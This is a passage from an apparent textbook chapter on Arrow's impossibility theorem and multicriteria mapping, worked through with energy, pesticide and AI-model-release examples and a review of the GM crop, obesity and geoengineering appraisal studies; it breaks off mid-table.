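The minister takes a vote on each pair. Gas beats nuclear, nuclear beats wind, and wind beats gas, each by two votes to one. Whichever option the minister picks, two of the three advisers would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785.

The minister can get any result by choosing the order of the votes. If the first vote is between gas and nuclear, gas wins and then loses to wind. If it is between nuclear and wind, gas wins overall, and if it is between wind and gas, nuclear wins overall. In each case the minister could truthfully say that the winner was chosen by majority vote.

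Majority voting produces such a circle in only 12 of the 216 (6 × 6 × 6) ways that three people can rank three options without ties. In the other 204, it produces a clear ranking.

### What Arrow proved

Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. In his framework, a rule takes each person's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for the group. Rankings may contain ties, but they can't go round in a circle. There are at least three options and a finite number of people, with at least two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions in their modern form:

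1. The rule works for any set of rankings that people might submit.
2. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's order of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

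Arrow proved that no rule that always produces a ranking can meet all four conditions. Majority voting on pairs meets them, but as the advisers found, its results can go in a circle instead of forming a ranking. This can't happen with only two options, because a circle needs at least three.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved that any procedure that satisfies the four conditions without guaranteeing a ranking will, for some set of preferences, produce a circle through every option. With ten options, for example, the circle can include all ten and leave no clear winner.

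### Why the conditions conflict

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) includes a proof, with almost no algebra, that any rule meeting the first three conditions has a dictator. The steps below use the three energy options and any number of advisers.

1. Suppose every adviser ranks wind either first or last. The group must then rank it first or last as well. If it didn't, some option, say gas, would be at least as high as wind, and wind would be at least as high as the other, nuclear. Now let every adviser put nuclear above gas without moving wind. Nobody has changed their order of gas and wind, or of wind and nuclear, so by independence the group still places gas at least as high as wind and wind at least as high as nuclear. That puts gas at least as high as nuclear. But everyone now prefers nuclear to gas, so the group must too, which is a contradiction.

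2. Start again with every adviser ranking wind last, so that the group does the same. The advisers then move wind from last to first, one at a time. By the end, the group must rank it first. Since wind can't stop in the middle, one adviser's move must take it from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top. Call this adviser Maria.

3. Suppose Maria now ranks gas first, wind second and nuclear third. Advisers who moved before her keep wind first, those after her keep it last, and all of them order gas and nuclear as they like. Everyone orders gas and wind as they did just before Maria's move, when wind was at the bottom, so the group prefers gas to wind. Everyone orders wind and nuclear as they did just after her move, when wind was at the top, so the group prefers wind to nuclear. The group therefore prefers gas to nuclear, even if Maria is the only one who does. By independence, this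 holds wherever people rank wind. The same argument works if she prefers nuclear to gas.

4. Repeating the argument with nuclear in wind's place finds an adviser who decides between gas and wind. This must be Maria, because her move in step 2 changed the group's order of those two while everyone else's ranking stayed the same. Repeating it with gas in wind's place shows that she also decides between wind and nuclear, so she is a dictator.

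The proof relies on a third option that people can rank between two others. It also relies on a finite number of people. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, notes that an infinite group need not have a dictator, but this exception doesn't help a regulator.

### Adding up how much people care

Arrow allowed the rule to use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Suppose the minister ignores this and asks each adviser to score the options from 0 to 10.

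| Adviser | Gas | Nuclear | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid engineer | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Climate scientist | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Campaigner | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 16 |

The circle disappears, and nuclear wins. But perhaps the campaigner lives next to the proposed reactor and has twice as much at stake as the others. If the minister doubles the campaigner's scores, wind wins with 26, while gas and nuclear get 18 each.

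The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences avoids Arrow's impossibility result only if analysts can also compare those strengths between people. The minister's scale already makes such a comparison, because it treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to all three advisers.

In 1955, the Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi gave a strong argument for adding utilities. He assumed that each person, and the group, chooses between gambles by maximising expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so someone still has to decide how much the campaigner's scores should count. It also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities,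 so it can't settle a dispute in which experts disagree about those too.

Cost-benefit analysis uses money as the common scale. Suppose a factory owner would pay £1,000 to build a plant, and each of four neighbours would pay £200 to stop it. The analyst finds a net benefit of £200 and recommends the plant. But if the owner is rich and £200 matters as much to each neighbour as £1,000 does to the owner, the neighbours together lose four times as much as the owner gains. Analysts can give extra weight to poorer people's money, but they have to choose how much.

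In 2016 Stirling criticised the combined preference function, which he described as implicitly central to both cost-benefit analysis and risk assessment, and cited Arrow in support. Arrow's theorem doesn't support this criticism, because an analyst who adds up money is using information that Arrow excluded. A better objection, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is that a pound is not worth the same to everyone.

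Grades are a less demanding alternative to scores. Each adviser could call an option "excellent", "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and the minister could rank the options by their middle grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are rewritten for grades, and that Arrow recognised the possibility late in life. But the method works only if the advisers mean much the same thing by "good", so, like scoring, it depends on comparing people's judgements.

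### Options on a line

The pesticide regulator has an easier problem than the minister because approval, limits and refusal lie on a line from lenient to strict. Suppose the manufacturer joins the farmer and the angler, and prefers approval, then limits, then refusal. On the earlier figures, the farmer prefers limits, then approval, then refusal, while the angler prefers refusal, then limits, then approval. Each of them has a favourite point on the line and likes an option less the further it is from it in either direction.

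Economists call such preferences single-peaked. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. Here the middle voter is the farmer, so the regulator would choose limits.

This way out gives up the condition that the rule must work for any set of rankings. When three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. Each of the three energy options is some adviser's last choice, so no line makes all the advisers' preferences single-peaked. This is likely to be common under ambiguity, because people who disagree about what counts as harm will often disagree about which line to place the options on. Discussion may help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from Christian List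 and colleagues that it sometimes brings preferences closer to single-peaked.

A regulator can also make the options fall on a line from lenient to strict by leaving some out. If the pesticide were compared with organic farming and a pest-resistant crop, people might no longer agree on the order.

### Giving up independence

The Borda count gives each option points for its place in a ranking. Suppose the minister adds coal to the list, making four options, and first place earns four points, second three, third two and last one. Two new advisers rank the options gas, wind, nuclear, coal, and a third ranks them wind, nuclear, coal, gas. Wind wins with 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 points, while gas gets 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.

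If the minister had asked only about gas and wind, with two points for first place and one for second, gas would have won by 5 to 4. The minister could reverse that result by adding nuclear and coal to the list, even though nobody would have changed their mind about gas and wind. Minimax regret had a similar flaw when the pesticide regulator considered a subsidy that nobody wanted.

An adviser can also gain from ranking options dishonestly in a Borda count. If the third adviser actually thinks gas is second best, gas wins with 11 points under an honest ranking, but the adviser can make wind win by ranking gas last. Borda reportedly replied to this complaint that his scheme was for honest people.

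Some economists think these drawbacks are worth accepting. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, objects that independence stops a voting rule from reflecting how strongly people feel. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) explains that Maskin would let a third option affect the group's order of two others only when somebody moves it into or out of the space between them. He proved that only the Borda count satisfies this weaker condition together with several others that nearly all voting rules meet.

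An adviser who ranks two options between wind and gas may well see a larger difference between wind and gas than an adviser who ranks them next to each other. But the size of the gap in the ranking also depends on which options the minister lists. If nuclear power is one of the options in between, and the minister lists three reactor designs separately, the gap grows even though the adviser feels no more strongly.

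In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) rejects independence as a requirement for ethical judgements and thinks economists were wrong to treat Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox.

A minister could also say that a decision requires only a choice, not a complete ranking. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, the only rules that satisfy Arrow's other conditions give power to an oligarchy. The group adopts any preference that all the oligarchy's members share, and any one of them can veto a preference. If everyone belongs to the oligarchy, the rule works much like an expert committee that decides by consensus. This would not help the minister, because the three original advisers disagree about every pair of options.

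### One analyst with several criteria

An appraisal may involve only one analyst and several criteria. In 1986 Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the same framework to industrial decisions of this kind, with criteria in place of voters. Suppose an analyst ranks the energy options by reliability, carbon emissions and accident hazard, and gets the same three rankings as the advisers. If the analyst always prefers whichever of two options is better on most criteria, the result will be the same circular preferences. Kenneth May had suggested in 1954 that this is why people in experiments often had circular preferences.

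The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a method for combining criteria need not work for every imaginable set of rankings. The same is true of a measured criterion such as carbon emissions. This reply works well for an analyst who already has the measurements for one decision, but less well for an agency that must choose its method before it has them.

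A stronger reply is that analysts usually have more than rankings. They may know how many tonnes of carbon each option would emit and how many hours of blackouts to expect. An analyst who decides how much extra carbon is acceptable to avoid an hour of blackouts can combine the two into one score, and Arrow's theorem no longer applies. Even the ban on dictators is less compelling when applied to criteria instead of citizens. It would be unfair to let one citizen settle every public decision, but an analyst might reasonably choose the safer option whenever two options differ in safety.

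Philosophers of science have had a similar debate. Okasha points out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that choosing between scientific theories by several criteria has the same formal structure as Arrow's problem, which could threaten the rationality of science. In *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, Lehtinen (2013) answers a related argument by saying that combining evidence differs in important ways from combining preferences. Appraisals of technology combine both, so the theorem is no reason to give up combining evidence about, for example, how often reactors fail.

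One analyst can rank the options consistently, but other people may reject the analyst's weights. Multicriteria mapping avoids this problem by letting each participant set their own weights, without adding up the results across people.

### Which claim survives

Stirling's main point does not depend on Arrow's theorem. If the regulator had ruled out full approval, the farmer and the angler would be arguing about only two options, too few for the theorem to apply. They would still disagree, and no study of the river could show that either was mistaken. Stirling gave similar examples in 2012, when he asked what kind of expertise could settle the relative importance of harm to adults versus children, workers versus citizens, present versus future generations, and humans versus animals.

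Arrow's theorem matters when someone accepts all this and asks an analyst to combine everyone's values with a neutral formula. If the formula uses only rankings, it must violate at least one of the four conditions. If it uses scores or money, someone has to decide how to compare them between people. Either way, choosing the formula is partly a value judgement, and the people who lose out can reasonably ask for the reasons behind it.

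The strong claim of 2001 goes too far. Arrow proved that no rule can meet his conditions for every possible set of rankings, not that every actual set is a problem. If all the minister's advisers rank wind above coal, any rule that respects unanimity will do the same. People can also agree on a choice without having identical values. In the county's choice between road safety measures, everyone who values a life at more than $3.2 million would choose the crash barriers. The political scientist William Riker similarly overstated the theorem in 1982 when he took it to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent.

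A single answer can still be meaningful when some people reject its assumptions. The county's figure of $132 million a year is clear to anyone who knows what value the analysts gave to a death.

The weak claim of 2010 holds, though it needs careful wording. The Borda count and cost-benefit analysis both produce a single answer, apart from ties, but other defensible methods may produce a different one. No analysis can therefore guarantee an answer that people must accept whatever their values. An analyst can check whether this matters in a particular case by working out the ranking separately with each party's values. If the same option comes first every time, the analyst can recommend it without combining anyone's preferences.

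## Carrying out a multicriteria mapping

Multicriteria mapping is an interview method that ranks options separately for each participant. Stirling developed it in the 1990s, and *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) describes the current version. Each participant chooses criteria, scores the options on them and decides how much each criterion matters. Software then calculates an overall figure for every option. The aim is to find out how the ranking changes with people's assumptions and priorities, and interviewers explain at the start that they are not looking for a single best option.

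The rest of this section uses an invented example. A company has built a powerful AI model, and a regulator is comparing three ways to release it: to everyone now, to vetted users only, or to everyone after a year's delay. The regulator's team interviews a software developer and a security researcher, though a real project would need more people.

### Before the interviews

The team starts with a question that people on all sides accept as fair, such as how a city can manage its waste more sustainably. For the AI model, "How soon should the company release it?" would be a poor choice, because it assumes that everyone should eventually have access.

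The team then defines a few core options, which every participant has to appraise so that the results are comparable. Together, the core options should cover the main differences between the courses of action people are proposing. Coburn and colleagues suggest no more than six when the participants are not specialists, though a project on maize farming in Kenya they use as an example had nine. They also advise the team to ask what the most obvious missing option is. In this case, that might be letting anyone download and modify the model.

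Participants can add their own options. Analysts usually can't compare these between people, because only one person has scored each one. But if several participants independently add the downloadable version, the team's list was probably too narrow.

The team tries to choose participants who cover the full range of views, rather than a representative sample. It begins with names from the literature and asks each person who else it should approach. People tend to suggest others they know, so the team also checks who would gain or lose from each option. A list of AI companies and their best-known critics might leave out hospitals that want to use the model and people whom fraudsters might target with it. On a contentious subject, a panel of people with opposing views can oversee the selection.

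Participants speak for themselves and not for their employers, and they don't have to be experts on everything they consider important. The team publishes participants' names only with their permission.

### Options and criteria

Coburn and colleagues give these timings for an interview with a specialist who is comfortable with numbers:

| Stage | Minutes | Recommended numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 10–20 | |
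| Options | 10–20 | Seven to nine to begin with, including any the participant adds |
| Criteria | 10–20 | Three or four to begin with, and about twelve at most |
| Scores | 60–90 | Two for each option under each criterion |
| Weights and ranks | 10–20 | One weight for each criterion |
| Closing | 10–20 | |

Interviewers plan for two hours and allow three at most. These timings are the same as in the first edition, Stirling and Coburn (2014), *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*. Participants can go back to an earlier stage at any time.

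Scoring takes the longest because the number of scores grows quickly with the number of options and criteria. Eight options and four criteria require 64 scores, which leaves about a minute for each. Nine options and twelve criteria require 216, which even in a 90-minute session leaves 25 seconds each, too little time to explain a judgement properly. But with only one or two criteria, each tends to be so broad that the scores become vague.

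A criterion is anything the participant considers when comparing the options. It has to apply to all of them, so that nobody can, for example, test for misuse only under the option they dislike. In *Guide to Multicriteria Evaluation for Environmental Justice Organisations* (Gerber, Rodríguez-Labajos and colleagues, 2013), the team prepares core criteria and participants can add to them. Coburn and colleagues generally advise against preparing any. A shared list makes the results easier to compare, but their advice seems better when people disagree about what counts as harm, since the list would settle part of that disagreement before the interviews.

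To keep the example short, the developer and the researcher choose the same two criteria: benefit to users and protection of the public from misuse.

### Principles that rule an option out

In a weighted sum, a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. Gerber and colleagues give the example of new jobs compensating for a loss of biodiversity. Some participants will not accept such a trade, however large the benefit, so multicriteria mapping also lets them set principles. For each principle, the participant marks every option as acceptable or unacceptable and gives a reason, instead of scoring it. An option that fails any principle appears as ruled out in that participant's results.

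A principle may express an ethical or legal objection, or it may set a minimum standard. The same concern can serve as both a principle and a criterion. For example, the researcher might reject any option that gives criminals easy access to the model, then score the remaining options on how well they protect the public. Participants who set several principles rank them by importance. If every option breaks at least one principle, the participant can look for the option that breaks only the least important.

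Many economists regard such absolute limits as irrational. Coburn and colleagues reply that a dictionary orders words in a similar way, putting every word that begins with A before any that begins with B, whatever letters follow. They add that even a committed utilitarian will usually agree that no profit could justify torturing children. Some absolute limits are therefore reasonable, but a limit on risk needs more care. If the researcher rejected every option with any chance of misuse, delay would fail too, because the company would still release the model a year later. The interviewer could ask what would make a rejected option acceptable. If the researcher answers "a large enough benefit", the concern is a criterion rather than an absolute limit.

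When one participant rules out an option on principle, the option remains available to everyone else. A chart combining several participants' results shows how many of them ruled it out.

### Two scores and the reasons for them

The participant gives every option a pessimistic and an optimistic score under each criterion. Any scale works if higher scores are better, and interviewers usually suggest 1 to 100. It is often easiest to score the best or worst option first and the others by comparison.

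Differences between scores should reflect how much the participant cares, so a gap of 20 points should matter twice as much as a gap of 10 anywhere on the scale. Participants should not use measurements such as costs in pounds as scores, because an extra £10,000 may matter more when an option is cheap than when it is expensive.

Raven, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Unpacking sustainabilities in diverse transition contexts*, give three reasons why one person's two scores may differ. The person may not know how well the option will work, it may work better in some places than in others, or the result may depend on wider conditions. Someone who has no such doubts can give the same score twice. The developer and the researcher agree on these scores:

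| Option | Benefit | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 70–100 | 0–60 |
| Vetted users only | 50–70 | 50–80 |
| Delay | 0–30 | 70–100 |

The interviewer writes down the assumptions behind the scores. For "release now", the score for protection might be 0 if criminals can easily get round the model's safeguards and 60 if they mostly can't. The software requires a note for the lowest and highest score under each criterion.

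Coburn and colleagues tell participants to base both scores on what is reasonably likely, not on the most extreme case they can imagine. This keeps the ranges from becoming uselessly wide, but a remote catastrophe may not affect the pessimistic score. A participant who is worried about one should say so in the notes or set a principle.

### From weights to ranks

After a short break, the participant gives each criterion a weight. They can start with 10 for the least important criterion and work upwards, or share out 100 points. The developer gives 70 points to benefit and 30 to protection, while the researcher gives 30 to benefit and 70 to protection.

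The software first normalises the scores, which means putting every criterion on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest and highest scores are those of any option under that criterion, counting both pessimistic and optimistic ones. The software also divides each weight by the total, so the developer's weights become 0.7 and 0.3. An option's rank is then the weighted sum of its normalised scores:

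rank = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here w is a criterion's weight, s is the option's normalised score and n is the number of criteria. The software calculates this once with the pessimistic scores and once with the optimistic ones, and displays the results on a scale from 0 to 100. (The word "rank" is confusing, because it means an overall score here and a high one is good.)

In the example, scores under both criteria already run from 0 to 100, so normalising them just divides them by 100. On the 100-point scale, the developer's pessimistic rank for vetted release is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 50, and the optimistic one is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 = 73. The full results are:

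| Option | Developer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 49–88 | 21–72 |
| Vetted users only | 50–73 | 50–77 |
| Delay | 21–51 | 49–79 |

The interviewer hides the ranks until the participant has weighted every criterion, then shows them and asks whether anything is surprising. The participant can change the weights freely, but should change a score only for a specific reason, such as a fact they had forgotten. If they change a score just because they dislike the result, the interviewer allows the change but records it.

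Participants can adjust the weights until their favourite option comes first, so the final ranks are not independent evidence that it is the best. They do show which priorities would justify choosing it, which helps anyone who has to judge the argument. Saving the first set of ranks as well as the last would help readers see how much each participant changed them.

### What a weight refers to

A criterion's weight must reflect how much the participant cares about the gap between the worst and best performance under that criterion. People often choose weights by asking which criterion matters more in general, but that question is not specific enough for the formula.

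Suppose the three release plans offered almost the same protection, and the worst would lead to one more spam email a year than the best. Normalising would still give the worst plan 0 and the best plan 1. If a researcher gave protection 70% of the weight because they thought safety mattered more than convenience, that one email would count for more than the whole difference in benefit. To help avoid this, the software shows participants the best and worst options under each criterion while they choose the weights.

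The weights also need reviewing whenever the list of options changes. Suppose the researcher sets a principle that rules out immediate release, and an analyst deletes that option and recalculates. Benefit scores now run from 0 to 70 and protection scores from 50 to 100. With the old weights, the pessimistic rank is 21 for vetted release and 28 for delay. Delay is now ahead, although it was one point behind before and nobody has changed their mind about either option.

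The old weights no longer express the same priorities, because the gap in protection has shrunk to 50% of its earlier size and the gap in benefit to 70%. To correct for this, the researcher should multiply the protection weight of 0.7 by 0.5 and the benefit weight of 0.3 by 0.7. This gives 0.35 and 0.21, or 62.5% and 37.5% of the total. Vetted release then leads again, by 27 to 25.

### Reading the result

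Both participants rank vetted release first under the pessimistic scores. Under the optimistic scores, the developer ranks immediate release first and the researcher ranks delay first. The two could therefore agree on vetted release if both wanted to guard against a bad outcome, even though they have opposite priorities.

The lead is only one point in each case, so it's worth checking how far the weights could move before it disappeared. If w is the weight on benefit, the pessimistic ranks are:

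Release now: 70w

Vetted users only: 50w + 50(1 − w) = 50

Delay: 70(1 − w)

Vetted release ranks first when w is between about 29% and 71%. The developer's and the researcher's values of w are both just inside that range, and vetted release would have a bigger lead for anyone with more moderate priorities. With the optimistic scores, it ranks first only when w is between about 33% and 40%.

A pessimistic rank also assumes that everything goes badly at once, which may not be realistic. Suppose the main doubt is how capable the model will be. A very capable model would be more useful to both honest users and criminals, so high benefit would go with low protection. The developer's rank for immediate release is then 67 if the model is weak (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 60) and 70 if it is strong (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0). The figures for vetted release are 59 and 64. Immediate release now ranks higher in both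 cases, so the developer has no reason to compromise.

An analyst can't tell from the ranks alone which of these readings is right. The answer depends on the assumptions behind each score, so the interviewer's notes matter as much as the numbers.

### Comparing perspectives without averaging them

The simplest way to compare participants is to put their ranks side by side, as in the table above. When there are too many participants for that, analysts sort them into groups with similar views, and try several groupings because there is no single correct one. For each option, the software draws a thin line from the lowest to the highest rank given by anyone in a group, and a thick bar between the group's average pessimistic and average optimistic ranks.

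The bar can make a group look more united than it is. If the developer and the researcher were in one group, the averages would be 35–80 for immediate release, 50–75 for vetted release and 35–65 for delay. Delay is the researcher's first choice under optimism, but someone who saw only the averages would think it had little support. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same to both people, which is the problem with adding up utilities raised in the discussion of Arrow's theorem.

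Coburn and colleagues suggest a second method, which compares two options at a time within each participant's own results. For options A and B, with pessimistic ranks P and optimistic ranks O, they calculate the separation:

separation = |P_A − P_B + O_A − O_B| ÷ (2 × (larger O − smaller P))

A separation of 0 means the two ranges have the same midpoint, and 1 is the largest possible value. The participant leans towards an option if its pessimistic and optimistic ranks are both higher than the other option's. If each option has one of the higher ranks, there is no clear lean.

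| Pair of options | Developer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Release now and vetted users | No clear lean (0.18) | Vetted users (0.30) |
| Vetted users and delay | Vetted users (0.49) | No clear lean (0.02) |
| Release now and delay | Release now (0.49) | Delay (0.30) |

Neither participant leans against vetted release, but one leans toward immediate release over delay and the other leans the opposite way. An average would hide that conflict. A chart with one coloured cell per participant can show the same information for dozens of people.

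In the manual, Coburn and colleagues then add up these leanings across participants to produce a single "merit order" of the options. This is another kind of averaging, with the drawbacks they describe elsewhere. It also fits poorly with the "plural and conditional" contribution to policy that Coburn, Bone and colleagues (2021), in *Appraising research policy instrument mixes*, wanted from the method.

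The manual's measure of disagreement also has a technical problem. The manual has one figure for uncertainty, the width of participants' own ranges, and another for ambiguity, how far participants differ. But it defines "mean ambiguity" as the average optimistic figure minus the average pessimistic figure, which always equals the average width of the ranges, the manual's "mean interval uncertainty". Suppose one participant gives an option a rank of exactly 20 and another gives it exactly 80. They disagree sharply, but their mean ambiguity is zero. If both instead gave it 40–60, they would agree completely and have a mean ambiguity of 20. Analysts should look at the individual ranks instead.

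### How the procedure goes wrong

**Overlapping criteria** count the same concern twice. Suppose a third participant cares equally about benefit and protection. With the optimistic scores, immediate release comes first with 80, ahead of vetted release with 75 and delay with 65. If the participant splits protection into "preventing misuse" and "preventing crime", gives each option the same score on both, and weights all three criteria equally, protection gets two-thirds of the total weight. Immediate release then falls to last place with 73, behind the other two at 77. The interviewer should ask how the two criteria differ and help the participant define one so that it excludes the other.

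A less common problem arises when one criterion determines whether another is good or bad. For instance, a participant may think rapid uptake of the model is good if the model is safe and bad if it isn't. A weighted sum can't represent this dependence. If the effect is small, the participant can widen the range of scores and explain why. If it is large, they need to redefine one criterion, for example as "rapid uptake, assuming the safeguards work".

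Interviewers can easily give **leading prompts** by accident. "Are you worried about terrorism?" suggests a criterion to the participant. A more neutral question is "What else would make one option better than another?" If a participant can't think of any criteria, the interviewer may mention broad headings such as cost or ethics. Even an example of weighting can influence people, so an interviewer who explains the process with a weight of 24 for cost and 12 for public health should also repeat the example with the weights swapped.

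Scores and weights are hard to interpret without a record of the **reasons** for them. According to the University of Sussex's short web guide *Multi Criteria Mapping*, participants can choose them freely but have to justify their choices. The interviewer should therefore ask about apparent contradictions, such as a favourable description followed by a low score, without suggesting which is right. Coburn and colleagues recommend recording the interview and completing the notes as soon as possible afterwards. Analysts then read every transcript and mark the useful passages, typically 10 to 25 in each.

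**A skewed choice of participants** distorts the results most when someone averages them. Suppose the team interviews one developer and several security researchers who all give the same answers as the first researcher. The team could give any of three options the highest average optimistic rank by choosing how many researchers to invite. Immediate release ranks highest with two researchers, vetted release with four, and delay with twelve, although vetted release is nobody's first choice under optimism.

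Keeping the perspectives separate removes this problem, because ten more identical interviews would not add a new view, but it doesn't help if a view is missing. The hospital that wants to use the model might have added an option for medical users or scored delay much lower, and readers could not tell this from the developer's or the researcher's results. The team should therefore publish a list of the kinds of people it approached, including those who declined, so that readers can see who is missing.

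## What multicriteria mapping studies have found

Stirling and Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK, a group concerned about genetic modification, piloted multicriteria mapping in 1998 and 1999, during a fierce British argument over GM food. The food company Unilever paid for the work and a round table of organisations with widely different views oversaw it, a mix of backers that made the results harder for either side to dismiss.

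For their report *Rethinking risk*, Stirling and Mayer (1999) interviewed 12 people from government, universities, industry and campaign groups about ways to grow oilseed rape. The six core options were organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three sets of rules. One set required farmers to keep GM crops separate and label them, another added monitoring after release, and the third relied on voluntary limits on where farmers grew them. Participants added 18 options of their own and chose 117 criteria in all, or about ten each. Every participant, including those from government and industry, chose at least one criterion that the official approval process did not cover.

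Organic farming did better than the GM options on environmental criteria under a wide range of perspectives, and it also tended to do best overall. However, Gerber and colleagues report that the GM options were clearly best for three participants, all linked to government or industry. For two others with such links, the ranking depended on conditions, and organic farming sometimes ranked higher. Only government advisers preferred voluntary controls to legal ones, although voluntary controls were the government's policy at the time. Conventional intensive farming did rather badly under every perspective.

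The gap between the two sides was narrower than their public statements suggested. One participant from the biotechnology industry rated organic farming as highly as any GM option. An opponent of GM crops accepted that some of them, at their best, might match some non-GM options at their worst. Another participant, however, put 100% of the weight on human health, ranked every GM option top and every other option bottom, and expressed no uncertainty.

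The scores are the participants' own judgements, so these results can't establish that organic farming is better. But a regulator who asks only whether a GM crop is acceptable, and never compares it with organic farming, would miss that many people, including some in industry, think organic farming might be as good or better.

### What the participants disagreed about

Participants differed most over which issues to include, how to define them and how to measure performance. Stirling and Mayer concluded that weights explained only part of the difference between the participants' rankings, and that technical uncertainty was not the main reason for it.

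This conclusion depends partly on how the analyst classifies disagreements. If one participant gives farm incomes a weight of 20% and another never mentions them, the second has in effect given them a weight of zero, so an analyst could call this a disagreement about weights. The distinction between choosing criteria and weighting them still matters to anyone designing an appraisal, because an agency that fixed the criteria itself and asked people only to weight them could not record a concern missing from its list.

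*A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001), the journal article on the pilot, concludes that the method was feasible and that the specific findings offered "modest insights" for policy.

### Obesity in nine countries

The European Union funded a much larger project, PorGrow, which applied the method to obesity. Between November 2004 and May 2005, researchers interviewed 189 people in nine countries, including farmers, advertisers, teachers and health officials. They asked everyone to appraise seven core policies and offered 13 optional ones.

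*Policy options for responding to obesity*, a summary from Stirling's research unit, SPRU, reports that better sports facilities came first among the core policies, followed by nutrition labels and controls on food advertising. Taxes on foods that promote obesity came last in all seven groups of participants. Among the optional policies, participants most liked teaching about food and health in schools.

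The groups agreed more about the order of the policies than about how good they were. Large food businesses and public health specialists put the top four core policies in the same order, but the businesses gave labelling lower overall scores than other groups did. The researchers also looked at what the critics of each contested policy liked about it:

| Policy | Groups that scored it highest | Groups that scored it lowest | Advantages the low scorers saw |
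|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and transport that encourage exercise | Public interest groups, policy-makers, public service providers | Large food businesses | Other health benefits, popularity, possible effect on obesity |
| Controls on food advertising | Public interest groups, public service providers, public health specialists | Large food businesses, other large companies, policy-makers | Other health benefits, popularity, possible gains for industry |
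| Nutrition labels | Small food and fitness businesses, policy-makers, public service providers, public health specialists | Large food businesses | Popularity, feasibility, possible effect on obesity |
| Taxes on foods that promote obesity | None | Five of the seven groups | Social benefits, other health benefits, revenue |

A minister could use the last column to see what might win over opponents. An average score would not help with that.

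González-Zapata, Alvarez-Dardet and colleagues (2009), in *Policy options for obesity in Europe*, compared the 27 public health specialists with the other 162 participants and found the two groups' average rankings surprisingly similar. They suggested that the specialists' views had spread through society. This is possible, but the similarity could also come from averaging, because the other participants varied far more among themselves and opposing views can cancel out. González-Zapata and colleagues also warn that averaging loses information.

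A bigger problem is that a popular policy may not work. SPRU cites an American experiment with school vending machines in which halving the price of low-fat snacks raised purchases by 20%, while health messages had little effect. Yet PorGrow's participants ranked education near the top and taxes and subsidies near the bottom. One experiment on snacks can't settle how to reduce obesity, but it is a good reason to check participants' beliefs against evidence before acting on them.

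Many participants also said that education would fail unless healthier food and places to exercise were available. The method scores each policy separately, so the rankings can't show how well two policies would work together. The researchers learned from the interviews that some policies depended on others, and recommended a package of measures.

### How reliable were the obesity rankings?

The optional policies had an unfair advantage because participants who disliked one could leave it out. Medication for weight control ranked fifth among the optional policies in the four Mediterranean countries, but only about four of more than 80 participants there scored it. SPRU acknowledges this bias and estimates that cutting the optional scores by about 10% might be enough to correct it. That may be reasonable on average, but no general correction can make a ranking based on about four people reliable.

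SPRU had planned no formal validation, but two opportunities arose. At a meeting in Brussels in 2006, campaign and professional groups scored all 20 policies using a shorter version of the method. Their scores had a correlation of 0.66 with those of PorGrow's public interest groups (1 would be a perfect match). This is fairly good agreement, but one set of scores accounts for only about 44% of the variation in the other (0.66²).

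The other comparison was with a series of meetings about child obesity in 14 countries. SPRU says the findings closely matched PorGrow's in both comparisons, but subsidies for healthy food were among the most popular policies at the national meetings and among the least popular in PorGrow. The meetings' focus on children may explain some of the difference.

The researchers also tested whether self-interest had distorted the results. For each policy, they removed the kinds of participant who stood to gain or lose from it and recalculated the average scores. These typically changed by less than 1%, and their correlation with the originals was 0.99. The test is weaker than it looks because the researchers removed at most seven of the 21 kinds of participant for any policy, so both sets of averages came mostly from the same people.

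### Adding citizens

Both projects relied on specialists and representatives of organisations. *Deliberative mapping*, by Burgess, Stirling and colleagues, describes a version of the method that adds group discussion. Members of the public meet in panels, question specialists and score the options, while the specialists make their own appraisal. According to the University of Sussex's *Case studies*, four panels in the London borough of Camden used this version to consider the shortage of kidneys for transplant. Some policies came out clearly ahead despite wide disagreement.

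A later study, *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change* (Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan, 2014), applied deliberative mapping to geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate). In 2012, 13 citizens from Norfolk and 12 specialists took part. The citizens attended a one-day workshop and, several weeks later, two half-day sessions. The specialists gave two interviews each. The citizens developed 32 criteria and the specialists 61.

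Everyone appraised seven core options, and the two strands produced similar overall rankings:

| Position | Core options |
|---|---|
| Highest | Voluntary low-carbon living; offshore wind |
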